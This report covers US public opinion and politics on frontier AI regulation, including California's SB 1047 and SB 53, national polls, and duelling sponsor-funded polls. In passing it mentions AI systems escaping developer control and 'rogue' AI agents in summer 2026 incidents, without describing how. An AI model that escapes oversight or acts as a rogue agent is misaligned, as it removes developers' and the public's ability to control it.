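# Public opinion and political coalitions on AI safety regulation in the United States

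## Frontier AI rules in the United States: terms, actors and kinds of evidence

Frontier AI regulation covers the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the United States, the states rather than Congress have passed these laws. California enacted the best-known one, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. Supporters of these laws worry mainly about rare and very large harms, such as AI giving expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack on a power grid, or a system escaping its developer's control. Opponents worry that early rules for a young technology will slow it down or drive out smaller firms. How many people support each side is a separate question from how much each side influences the text of a law.

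### Frontier models and thresholds

In ordinary speech, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines it as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "foundation model" learns from broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. The count of operations includes later rounds of training, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to. The heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

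Lawmakers would rather set thresholds by a model's dangers than by its training compute, but nobody can measure those dangers before the model exists. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a panel that Newsom convened after the veto, explained the problem in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Developers can estimate compute before training, but test results come only after training, and effects on the public only after release. A rule that requires precautions before or during training therefore needs a threshold that a company can apply to itself early. A compute threshold also covers very few firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) states that "only a few" can carry out frontier training runs, and that each makes one or two a year. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) judged compute the best available threshold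 that is clear, measurable and verifiable, but conceded that any threshold will become obsolete.

Training compute for leading systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of 10^26 operations. At that rate, the leading models would cross the 10^26 threshold in about twenty months, and ordinary models would follow. A training threshold also misses capability that developers add after training, for instance by letting a model work longer on each answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) therefore treats it only as a first screen. The working group advised against relying on compute alone and wanted lawmakers to be able to change both the metric and the number.

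In its July analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed a revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The working group had warned against measuring developers by their size, because small firms can build powerful models (its example was the Chinese company DeepSeek) and because such tests can cover large companies from other industries that do only a little AI work. SB 53 mostly avoids the second problem by applying its revenue test on top of the compute test. But a small firm with a very powerful model still has to disclose much less to the public than a firm with higher revenue.

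### Four kinds of rule

The ability to switch a model off illustrates how four kinds of rule differ. A disclosure rule requires the developer to publish whether it has that ability, while a mandatory safeguard requires the developer to build it. Under an audit rule, an outsider checks that the developer has done what the law or its own plan requires, and under a liability rule, the developer pays if the model does harm. The July 2025 committee analysis centered on this example. The committee's amendments to SB 53 would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to keep that capability.

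Disclosure is the least burdensome of the four, partly because companies already hold most of the information. The Constitution limits disclosure rules, because a duty to publish can amount to compelled speech. The working group noted that courts are more likely to uphold such a duty when the information is factual and uncontroversial. The usual objection is that publication alone neither prevents harm nor compensates anyone, and some scholars call the result "transparency washing". A statute can strengthen disclosure by requiring companies to follow the plans they publish, as SB 53 does for large developers, although each company still writes its own plan.

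Mandatory safeguards go further and require more of the state, because someone has to decide which precautions are adequate for a technology that changes every few months. Audits address a narrower problem, which is that developers and their contractors do most of the evaluation of their own models. The working group argued that outside evaluators are more numerous, varied and independent than internal teams, but AI auditing hardly existed as a profession when California took up the question. Liability lets companies choose their own precautions but deters carelessness because they may have to pay for any harm. It is weakest for catastrophes, which may cost more than any company can pay.

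### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The duties in the version that both houses passed that August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, and to expensive modifications of those models.

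Before training a model covered by the bill, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could be fully shut down, and write a safety and security protocol specific enough for a third party to tell whether the developer was following it. The public would have seen a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could have requested the full version. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and keep records that let others repeat the tests. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of similar gravity. The bill would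 have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. It would also have had to report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours. A state agency would have issued regulations to update the compute threshold and set audit rules, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The board would have had seats for the open-source community, the AI industry, academics, and experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.

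The Attorney General could have sued violators of SB 1047. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. The maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest model the bill covered, and ten times as much for a billion-dollar training run. Courts could also have awarded damages and issued orders. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, accordingly described the bill as imposing a form of liability on developers, so SB 1047 combined all four kinds of rule.

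Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill held large models to stringent standards even for basic functions, without considering where a system was used, whether it made critical decisions or whether it handled sensitive data. He wanted rules that were based on empirical evidence about where AI systems were heading and that could keep pace with them.

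In his veto message, Governor Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences, and rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI. He did not specifically object to the bill's audits, shutdown capability or penalties. His central complaint was that the bill focused on the largest models, but the later law keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test that narrows the group covered even further. A veto message gives only the reasons a governor chooses to state, and Newsom also faced outside pressure. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes heavy opposition from technology industry groups and criticism from former US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi.

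### Preemption and the move to the states

Preemption means that a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. Valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, so Congress could displace California's rules, either by replacing them with national standards or by barring states from acting. SB 1047 included a clause stating that federal law could preempt it. SB 53 preempts frontier AI rules that California's cities and counties might adopt.

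President Biden's Executive Order 14110 imposed modest reporting duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Because it was an executive order, the Trump administration could revoke it without Congress, and did so in January 2025. Congress had passed no statute to take its place. Governor Newsom had already written that a California-only approach might be warranted, "especially absent federal action by Congress". The law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that SB 53 followed a failed attempt in Congress to halt state AI laws. With no federal rule to amend or defend, both camps turned to the states.

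Supporters and opponents of AI regulation can both prefer federal rules. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, told the legislature that frontier safety ideally belonged at the federal level, but it supported SB 53, arguing that the technology would advance before Washington acted. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also wanted federal leadership but criticised the bill, differing from Anthropic over what states should do in the meantime.

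### The actors

The companies with the most at stake are the AI developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz speak for the start-ups they have invested in. Trade associations lobby for their member companies, often taking positions that the members do not take in their own names. In California, the most active on AI are the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Unions, including the California Federation of Labor Unions and SEIU California, became involved in AI policy through their work on jobs and working conditions. AI safety groups, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Secure AI Project and the Future of Life Institute, focus mainly on catastrophic harm. Child-safety and consumer groups, such as Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight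 California, usually became involved through earlier campaigns over social media and the power of large technology companies. Some organisations fit more than one category, notably Encode, a youth-led group that works on both AI safety and harms to young people. In California, an organisation may also "sponsor" a bill, which means that it promotes the bill and often helps to draft it. The legislator who carries the bill is its "author".

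### How a California bill moves

A bill goes first to one or more policy committees in the house where it began, whose staff publish an analysis listing the organisations for and against it. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) took up SB 1047 on 2 April 2024. A bill that would cost the state money then goes to the appropriations committee, which places the more expensive bills on its "suspense file" and later decides on all of them at a single hearing. Bills held there die without a floor vote, and members need not explain why. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), a legislative tracking page, shows that SB 1047 was placed on the Senate's file on 6 May by seven votes to none, a procedural vote that does not measure support for the bill. It came off the file and passed the Senate on 21 May.

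The second house repeats the process, and the text keeps changing. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions of SB 1047 between 5 June and 22 August. Members can also amend a bill on the floor after committee review, and if the changes are large, the leadership may send it back to a committee for another hearing. SB 53 went through this "re-referral". The Assembly's privacy committee had already approved the bill but heard it again on 11 September 2025, six days after major amendments. If the second house changes a bill, the first must agree to the changes before the bill goes to the governor, who may sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. SB 1047 returned to the Senate after its veto, and the record in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024)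 ends with the veto still awaiting consideration.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A poll measures what share of people choose a given answer to a given question. With a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, researchers can calculate a margin of error for that share. Few respondents will have read a bill, so their support for it is largely support for the poll's one- or two-sentence description. Polls are also better at measuring which side people take than salience, which is how much an issue matters to them compared with others such as rent, wages or health care.

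Survey experiments test for causes by randomly assigning people different wordings or arguments and comparing their answers. A conjoint experiment varies many features of a policy or candidate at once to estimate how much each one affects people's choices. The setting is artificial, and an effect that appears minutes after someone reads a paragraph may not last through a campaign.

Positions filed with a committee show which organisations publicly support or oppose a particular bill, but they are poor evidence of each side's strength, because a union federation and a five-person start-up are each listed once. They can also be out of date. In its September 2025 analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. A company that files nothing may be indifferent,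 or it may be relying on its trade association to take a position.

Roll calls record how legislators voted on a particular text. Bargaining is usually over by then, so a lopsided vote may mean broad agreement or may mean that the contested parts were removed, and readers can tell which only by checking earlier drafts. Elections provide the least precise evidence. Campaign spending shows what donors will pay for, but a candidate who wrote an AI bill and lost may have lost because of the bill, because of housing, or because the other candidate was better known.

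## What national polls find about AI regulation

Most Americans tell pollsters that the government does too little to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* surveyed 1,330 adult citizens from 17 February to 20 March 2026 and found that 65 percent said this. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, asked a slightly different question and found that 74 percent said the government was not doing enough.

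Pollsters ask whether people worry about AI, want more regulation of it, trust the government to regulate it, and support particular rules. These attitudes are easy to confuse, but people can hold any one of them without the others. Someone may fear AI and still doubt that Congress could write a sensible law about it, and an enthusiast may want outside experts to test every new model. The four attitudes differ in how many people hold them, how far the parties disagree, and how much opinion has changed.

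### Worry about AI

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally.

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compares five surveys from the same year, by Pew, Gallup and Bentley University, Quinnipiac, Annenberg, and Ipsos. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. How lopsided the results looked depended heavily on whether people could choose a middle answer. Pew and Gallup offered one, and in each survey only 9 percent chose the positive answer. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, with no middle option, and 34 percent said more good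 while 55 percent said more harm. Headlines saying that a tenth of Americans feel positive about AI and headlines saying that a third do can therefore both be accurate.

Roser used only probability samples and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. As a warning about such panels, Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of respondents under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. Pew repeated the question with a probability sample and got 3 percent. YouGov, which conducts polls for CBS News and *The Economist*, draws on an opt-in panel, so its results deserve less weight here than those of the five surveys Roser compared.

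Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. It found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In February, 63 percent told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, even though Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16 percent chose (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*).

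Americans worry about much more than the disasters that frontier AI bills address. In March, 70 percent of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs, and 65 percent opposed an AI data center in their community. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73 percent were also very or somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". But when Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents doing so on their own. Respondents who say they want regulation could have any of these concerns in mind.

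### Wanting more regulation

Annenberg offered three answers about the government's efforts to regulate AI, and 65 percent chose "too little", 26 percent "about the right amount" and 8 percent "too much". Quinnipiac asked whether the government was "doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not", and 13 percent said it was, 74 percent said it was not and 13 percent had no opinion. The two surveys overlapped in time, so a change in opinion can't explain why twice as many people were satisfied in Annenberg's survey as in Quinnipiac's. The more likely reason is that people without a firm view tend to choose a middle answer like "about the right amount" when it is offered.

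In a Fox News poll, 40 percent of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37 percent called it very urgent (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). A Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly surveyed 1,002 voters from 15 to 18 May.

Worry explains part of this demand, but many optimists also want more rules. In Annenberg's poll, 83 percent of people who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country said the government had done too little, compared with 57 percent of those who expected equal good and bad and 43 percent of those who expected a very positive effect.

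Support for AI rules is broader than support for having the government write them. In an earlier Gallup survey, 97 percent agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but only 54 percent said the US government should create them. Nearly as many, 53 percent, wanted companies to draw up shared rules together (respondents could evidently choose both). A Fox News poll in May found a similar pattern: 54 percent of voters assigned a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation to the technology industry, 51 percent to the federal government and 39 percent to the states. When Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should lead, 52 percent preferred the federal government, which, unlike some states, has not passed a frontier AI law. Preferring federal leadership does not necessarily mean wanting Congress to stop the states from acting in the meantime.

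### Trust in government and companies

Many people who want the government to do more about AI doubt that it can regulate AI well. In January 2026, 63 percent of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Some respondents may lack confidence because Washington has done so little, in which case a law could restore it. Others may think that officials don't understand the technology, and a new law would not reassure them. The usual poll question does not distinguish between these two groups.

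Trust in government also depends on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that Democrats have become more likely than Republicans to doubt that the US government can regulate AI effectively, a reversal of the earlier pattern. The survey of adults ran from 17 to 23 February 2026. The shift probably reflects Democrats' distrust of the executive branch under President Trump more than a change in their views on regulation itself.

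In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent said that neither party could do a good job of handling AI, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent trusted the Republicans more. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) also report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

Americans also have little trust in AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45 percent had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29 percent had not much. In the 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey, only 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented respondents' interests. Five percent said yes and 47 percent said no, while 46 percent did not know enough to answer.

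In the earlier Gallup survey, 72 percent wanted independent experts to run safety tests on AI systems before release, while 54 percent wanted the government to write the rules. Independent testing may appeal to people who distrust both companies and the government because it provides an outside check without relying on an agency to carry it out. Among the four kinds of rule in California's debate, it is closest to an audit, which SB 1047 would have required every year.

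### Support for particular rules

Specific safeguards poll even better than regulation in general. In September, 86 percent told Quinnipiac they supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Separately, 91 percent thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Both figures are well above the 65 to 74 percent who said earlier in the year that the government was doing too little. The figures can differ because people who think current regulation is about right, or have no opinion of it, can still favour a safety standard.

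The polling firm Verasight asked about measures closer to those in frontier AI bills in a survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports that 89 percent of respondents supported making companies disclose safety-test results for their most powerful systems, 89 percent supported independent review before deployment, and 80 percent supported giving the federal government power to block a risky system. The four published answers on disclosure, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", add up to 100 percent, so nobody appears as undecided. Many people say they know little about AI, so some of the 34 percent who chose plain "support" were probably guessing.

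Support is nine points lower for the power to block than for disclosure, a small drop for a much stronger rule. Questions that make people choose how strict a rule should be are more revealing. In March, Quinnipiac asked what the federal government should do about AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements. Thirty-eight percent wanted a ban, 45 percent wanted mandatory disclosure and 11 percent wanted no regulation. More than four in five wanted a rule, but neither rule had a majority. The result was similar in September, when Quinnipiac offered four views of what AI companies should do about the pace of development. Thirty percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose slowing down. The dispute over SB 1047 and SB 53 was also about strictness, so a poll with only for-or-against answers can't show which approach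 people prefer.

Most Americans support some AI rules even after considering brief arguments about them. University of Maryland surveys present arguments before asking people for their views. Two policies in these surveys, including a ban on deepfakes in political campaigns, had 84 and 83 percent support in 2024, and neither figure has since changed by more than a few points. The result may not apply to rules for frontier models, because deepfakes are easier to picture than a model trained with 10^26 operations.

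### The partisan gap

In the Annenberg poll, 65 percent of respondents said the government has done too little, including 77 percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans. A majority of each group held this view, but the share was 24 percentage points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, who were almost evenly split.

The Republican majority in the Annenberg poll is also uncertain, because the margin of error is 3.5 points for the full sample and larger for each party. If Republicans made up about 40 percent of respondents, their margin would be roughly five and a half points, and the true figure could be a little under half. Quinnipiac's March poll makes a Republican majority more likely, since 59 percent of Republicans said that the government was not doing enough, 23 percent said that it was and 18 percent had no opinion. But the gap between the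 parties was wider than in the Annenberg poll, with 88 percent of Democrats saying that the government was not doing enough.

The size of the gap depends on the question:

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balara, May 2026 | Protect the public interest before promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Roser, on Pew, June 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI | 56% | 49% | 7 |
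| Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 88% | 59% | 29 |

The two widest gaps come from questions about the government's performance. With a Republican in the White House, people answering such questions are partly grading the president, and some Republicans who would welcome AI rules may be reluctant to say that their own side has failed. That can't be the whole explanation, because AP-NORC still found a 22-point gap when it asked about the pace of AI rather than the government.

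The parties may also be moving apart. In June 2025, 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. A year later, Pew's figures were 56 and 49 percent. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) concluded from an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults that AI was not a polarised issue. In September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. Only the Pew figures come from the same question, and the gap between the parties in them grew modestly, from one point to seven.

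Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that the government should give priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They disagreed more about limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries. In a Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently.

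Annenberg also compared AI with other issues by asking whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said better. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. In both parties, 22 percent said Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI, compared with 6 or 7 percent on immigration. Annenberg's researchers suggest that AI is too new for the parties to have settled positions. But 65 points is still a very large gap, and a question that names two rival candidates measures loyalty to them at least as much as opinions about AI. The comparison shows only that AI is less partisan than the most partisan issues in American politics.

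### Age, sex, education and use of AI

Young adults used to be an exception to the general pessimism about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June, for the first time, a majority of adults under 30 (55 percent) were more concerned than excited. Gallup also found that attitudes had worsened most among the young. They are particularly pessimistic about work. In Quinnipiac's polling, 81 percent of the youngest group, born from 1997 to 2008, expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 66 percent of baby boomers.

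Younger people feel less strongly about regulation. In the Fox News poll, 69 percent of voters under 30 called AI regulation urgent, compared with 84 percent of those aged 65 and over. In the younger group, 66 percent ranked protecting the public above promoting innovation, compared with 88 percent of the older group. But Quinnipiac found little difference between the youngest group and baby boomers on whether the government was doing enough, with 78 percent and 74 percent saying no. Among people born before 1946, the figure was 55 percent, mainly because 36 percent had no opinion. Age seems to affect how urgent people consider regulation more than whether they support it.

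Women are more worried than men, but only slightly more likely to want regulation. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 61 percent of women and 49 percent of men expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 75 percent of women and 72 percent of men said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

Among people with a four-year college degree, worry about AI is a poor measure of support for regulating it. They were less likely than others to expect more harm than good from AI (51 against 58 percent), but more likely to say that the government was not doing enough to regulate it (80 against 71 percent). Part of the second gap comes from people without degrees who said the government was doing enough or gave no opinion.

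How opinion varies with AI use is harder to study, because most published breakdowns are by age, sex and party, but occupation offers indirect evidence. In Quinnipiac's polling, 49 percent of white-collar workers said they used AI in their jobs, compared with 18 percent of blue-collar workers. White-collar workers were also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm in daily life, by 43 percent to 32 percent. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 50 percent were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything, but the more knowledgeable group was also more likely to expect more good than harm. Familiarity seems to give people stronger views in both directions.

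### Trends since 2023

Only repeated questions can show a trend, because comparing one pollster's 2023 figure with another's from 2026 would mix real change with differences in wording and sampling. Pew and Fox News have the longest series.

Pew has asked since 2021 whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI. The concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one that year, by five to one in June 2025, and by slightly more in June 2026. The 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition, but Pew treats the results as one series. Most of the decline in excitement had happened by August 2024, when 11 percent were more excited than concerned, compared with 9 percent now. Concern rose from 50 to 52 percent between June 2025 and June 2026, which could be sampling error. Fox News describes lack of confidence in the federal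 government's ability to regulate AI as largely unchanged since 2023.

Answers to other questions changed more sharply in the past year. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share telling Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent. The share expecting more good fell by only four points, while the share with no opinion fell by seven, so much of the change may have come from undecided people settling on a negative view. The share using AI tools for research rose from 37 to 51 percent over the same months, so a decline in use evidently does not explain the more negative views.

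Demand for regulation rose less, from 69 to 74 percent, partly because it was already high. In the Bentley-Gallup series, attitudes improved for two years before the share of adults saying AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to nearly 40 percent in 2026. Across the repeated questions, the public was already wary in 2023, survey results diverged somewhat for two years, and opinion then became more negative from 2025.

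In Quinnipiac's polls, expectations of harm from AI hardly changed after the AI incidents of summer 2026. In September, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, compared with 55 percent in March, and 34 percent expected more good both times. Quinnipiac ran the September poll after warnings about "rogue" AI agents had set off a public debate, when even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The latest Pew and Gallup surveys took place before July, so they don't measure any effect of the incidents.

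Opinion may have changed more narrowly, on catastrophic risk, since a rogue agent on a company's servers is more likely to affect what people think about catastrophes than about AI in their daily lives. YouGov's September headline that concerns were "rising quickly" fits this possibility, although the poll used an opt-in panel. Quinnipiac found 73 percent concerned about human survival, but this can't confirm a change because its March poll reported no matching question. The evidence so far favours a limited effect, with no visible change in the general view of AI and perhaps some increase in fear of its worst risks.

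### Knowledge, trade-offs and the cost of agreeing

Many respondents say they know little about AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 34 percent said they knew "just some" about it and 19 percent "hardly anything". Most poll questions concern AI in general, while frontier AI laws cover a handful of companies and a particular set of dangers. A parent worried about chatbots, a truck driver worried about automation and a homeowner worried about a data center can all say the government should do more, but SB 53 would not address any of those concerns.

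Few poll questions make respondents trade one goal for another. AP-NORC let respondents rate every goal as highly important, and many did. About eight in ten gave that rating to human control, about as many to protecting workers, and about half to promoting innovation. Fox News made respondents choose between the public interest and innovation, but "protecting the public interest" is hard to oppose. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a harder choice, between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. Eight in ten voters still preferred careful development. Quinnipiac also tested a tradeoff, though a mild one, by warning respondents that safety standards might slow development.

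None of these questions includes a drawback that respondents would feel themselves. Annenberg found that 57 percent expect AI to benefit medical research, so a pollster could ask whether people would wait longer for new treatments in return for safer models. Support might well remain high, but the 86 percent result doesn't show that it would, because that question mentioned only slower "development."

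People can also agree with a poll question without caring much about the issue. The same 86 percent includes people who would change their vote over AI safety and people who had never thought about it before the poll. Quinnipiac's figures on jobs suggest that this range may be wide. Although 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, only 30 percent of workers were concerned about losing their own.

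## Polls paid for by interested groups, and how wording changes the answer

Universities and news organisations rarely poll the public on a particular state bill. Most polls on specific AI bills come from organisations that want the bill to pass or fail, and the sponsor usually has a say in the questions. In 2024, polls for supporters of SB 1047 found that more than three-quarters of voters favoured it, while a poll promoted by its opponents found that just over a quarter did. Ordinary polling companies ran these surveys, and their results differed mainly because they described the bill differently.

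### Rival polls on SB 1047

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's co-sponsors, commissioned a statewide poll in May 2024, according to The American Prospect. The poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), told 800 likely voters that the bill would require companies "to test for safety risks" before releasing their most powerful AI systems. If the tests showed that a system could help to create biological weapons or shut down the power grid, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the Attorney General. The description mentioned no costs or objections. Support was 77 percent at first and 82 percent after respondents heard more about the bill's provisions.

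Another co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, reused that description almost word for word in September. For its *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), YouGov surveyed 1,136 registered voters nationwide, and 78 percent supported the bill. The two polls' results were one percentage point apart, although the polls were conducted four months apart with different methods, one in California and one nationwide.

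The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll with the opposite result. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, Rosenblatt (2024) reported that 28 percent of 1,005 likely voters supported SB 1047 and 46 percent opposed it. Rosenblatt's firm, Bold Decision, had told them that the bill would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", that "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California and take jobs with them. They read nothing about safety tests or disasters. Just before describing the bill, the firm had told them that AI could bring up to 11 million new jobs to the state within five years, and had asked how important it was for California to lead the industry.

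The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for regulation, gave respondents arguments from both sides in its *SB 1047 Survey* (July 2024). Fifty-nine percent supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it. Critics still objected to the wording, so the institute's director, Daniel Colson, wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of AI regulation. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 percent of 1,018 likely California voters supported the bill in mid-September and 25 percent opposed it.

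| Poll (all 2024) | What respondents learned first | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Safety tests, safeguards, enforcement | 77% | Not published |
| Economic Security Project Action, September (national) | Almost the same text | 78% | 12% |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September | Safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits, then arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |
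| AI Policy Institute, July | Safety tests and liability, then arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | A new agency, fines on start-ups, companies leaving | 28% | 46% |

The Chamber told The American Prospect that its question came directly from the bill's language. The question was partly based on the text, which at that point included a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and fines that could reach tens of millions of dollars. But the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which excludes "small startup companies". Senator Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring" and called it a push poll. Strictly, a push poll is a campaign call disguised as a survey, made by callers who don't care about the answers, whereas Bold Decision ran a real survey with a slanted question. The supporters' description was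 more accurate but also one-sided, since it left out the new state office and every cost.

The Chamber's question may have begun with an agency because the agency was unpopular. In the AI Policy Institute's July poll, which asked about eight parts of the bill separately, 74 percent supported requiring safety measures and 73 percent supported an emergency shutdown capability, but only 53 percent supported the Frontier Model Division, the least popular of the eight. Bold Decision's respondents read about that agency but none of the bill's most popular parts.

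Support also fell during the joint poll as respondents learned more. After the opening question, they considered further arguments, including the critics' view that the law should address AI's current harms and leave long-term risks to the federal government. Then 54 percent agreed more with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. Respondents next learned that the supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and SEIU California, and that the critics included Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor and many start-ups and investors. After that, 48 percent sided with the supporters and 33 percent with the critics. The supporters' lead had shrunk from 37 points on the opening question to 15. The later questions asked which side people agreed with rather than whether they supported the bill, so some of the drop may come from the change of question. Only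 an experiment that randomly assigns the arguments could separate their effect from that of the wording.

Many people who liked the description of SB 1047 had no firm view on what politicians should do about it. In July, 59 percent supported the bill, but only 47 percent of the same respondents said their legislators should vote for it, while the share unsure rose from 22 to 38 percent. In the national poll, Economic Security Project Action first asked about the bill with a "not sure" option, which 10 percent chose. It then asked, without that option, whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill. Support rose by two points, to 80 percent, and opposition by eight, to 20 percent, so most of the undecided evidently chose rejection.

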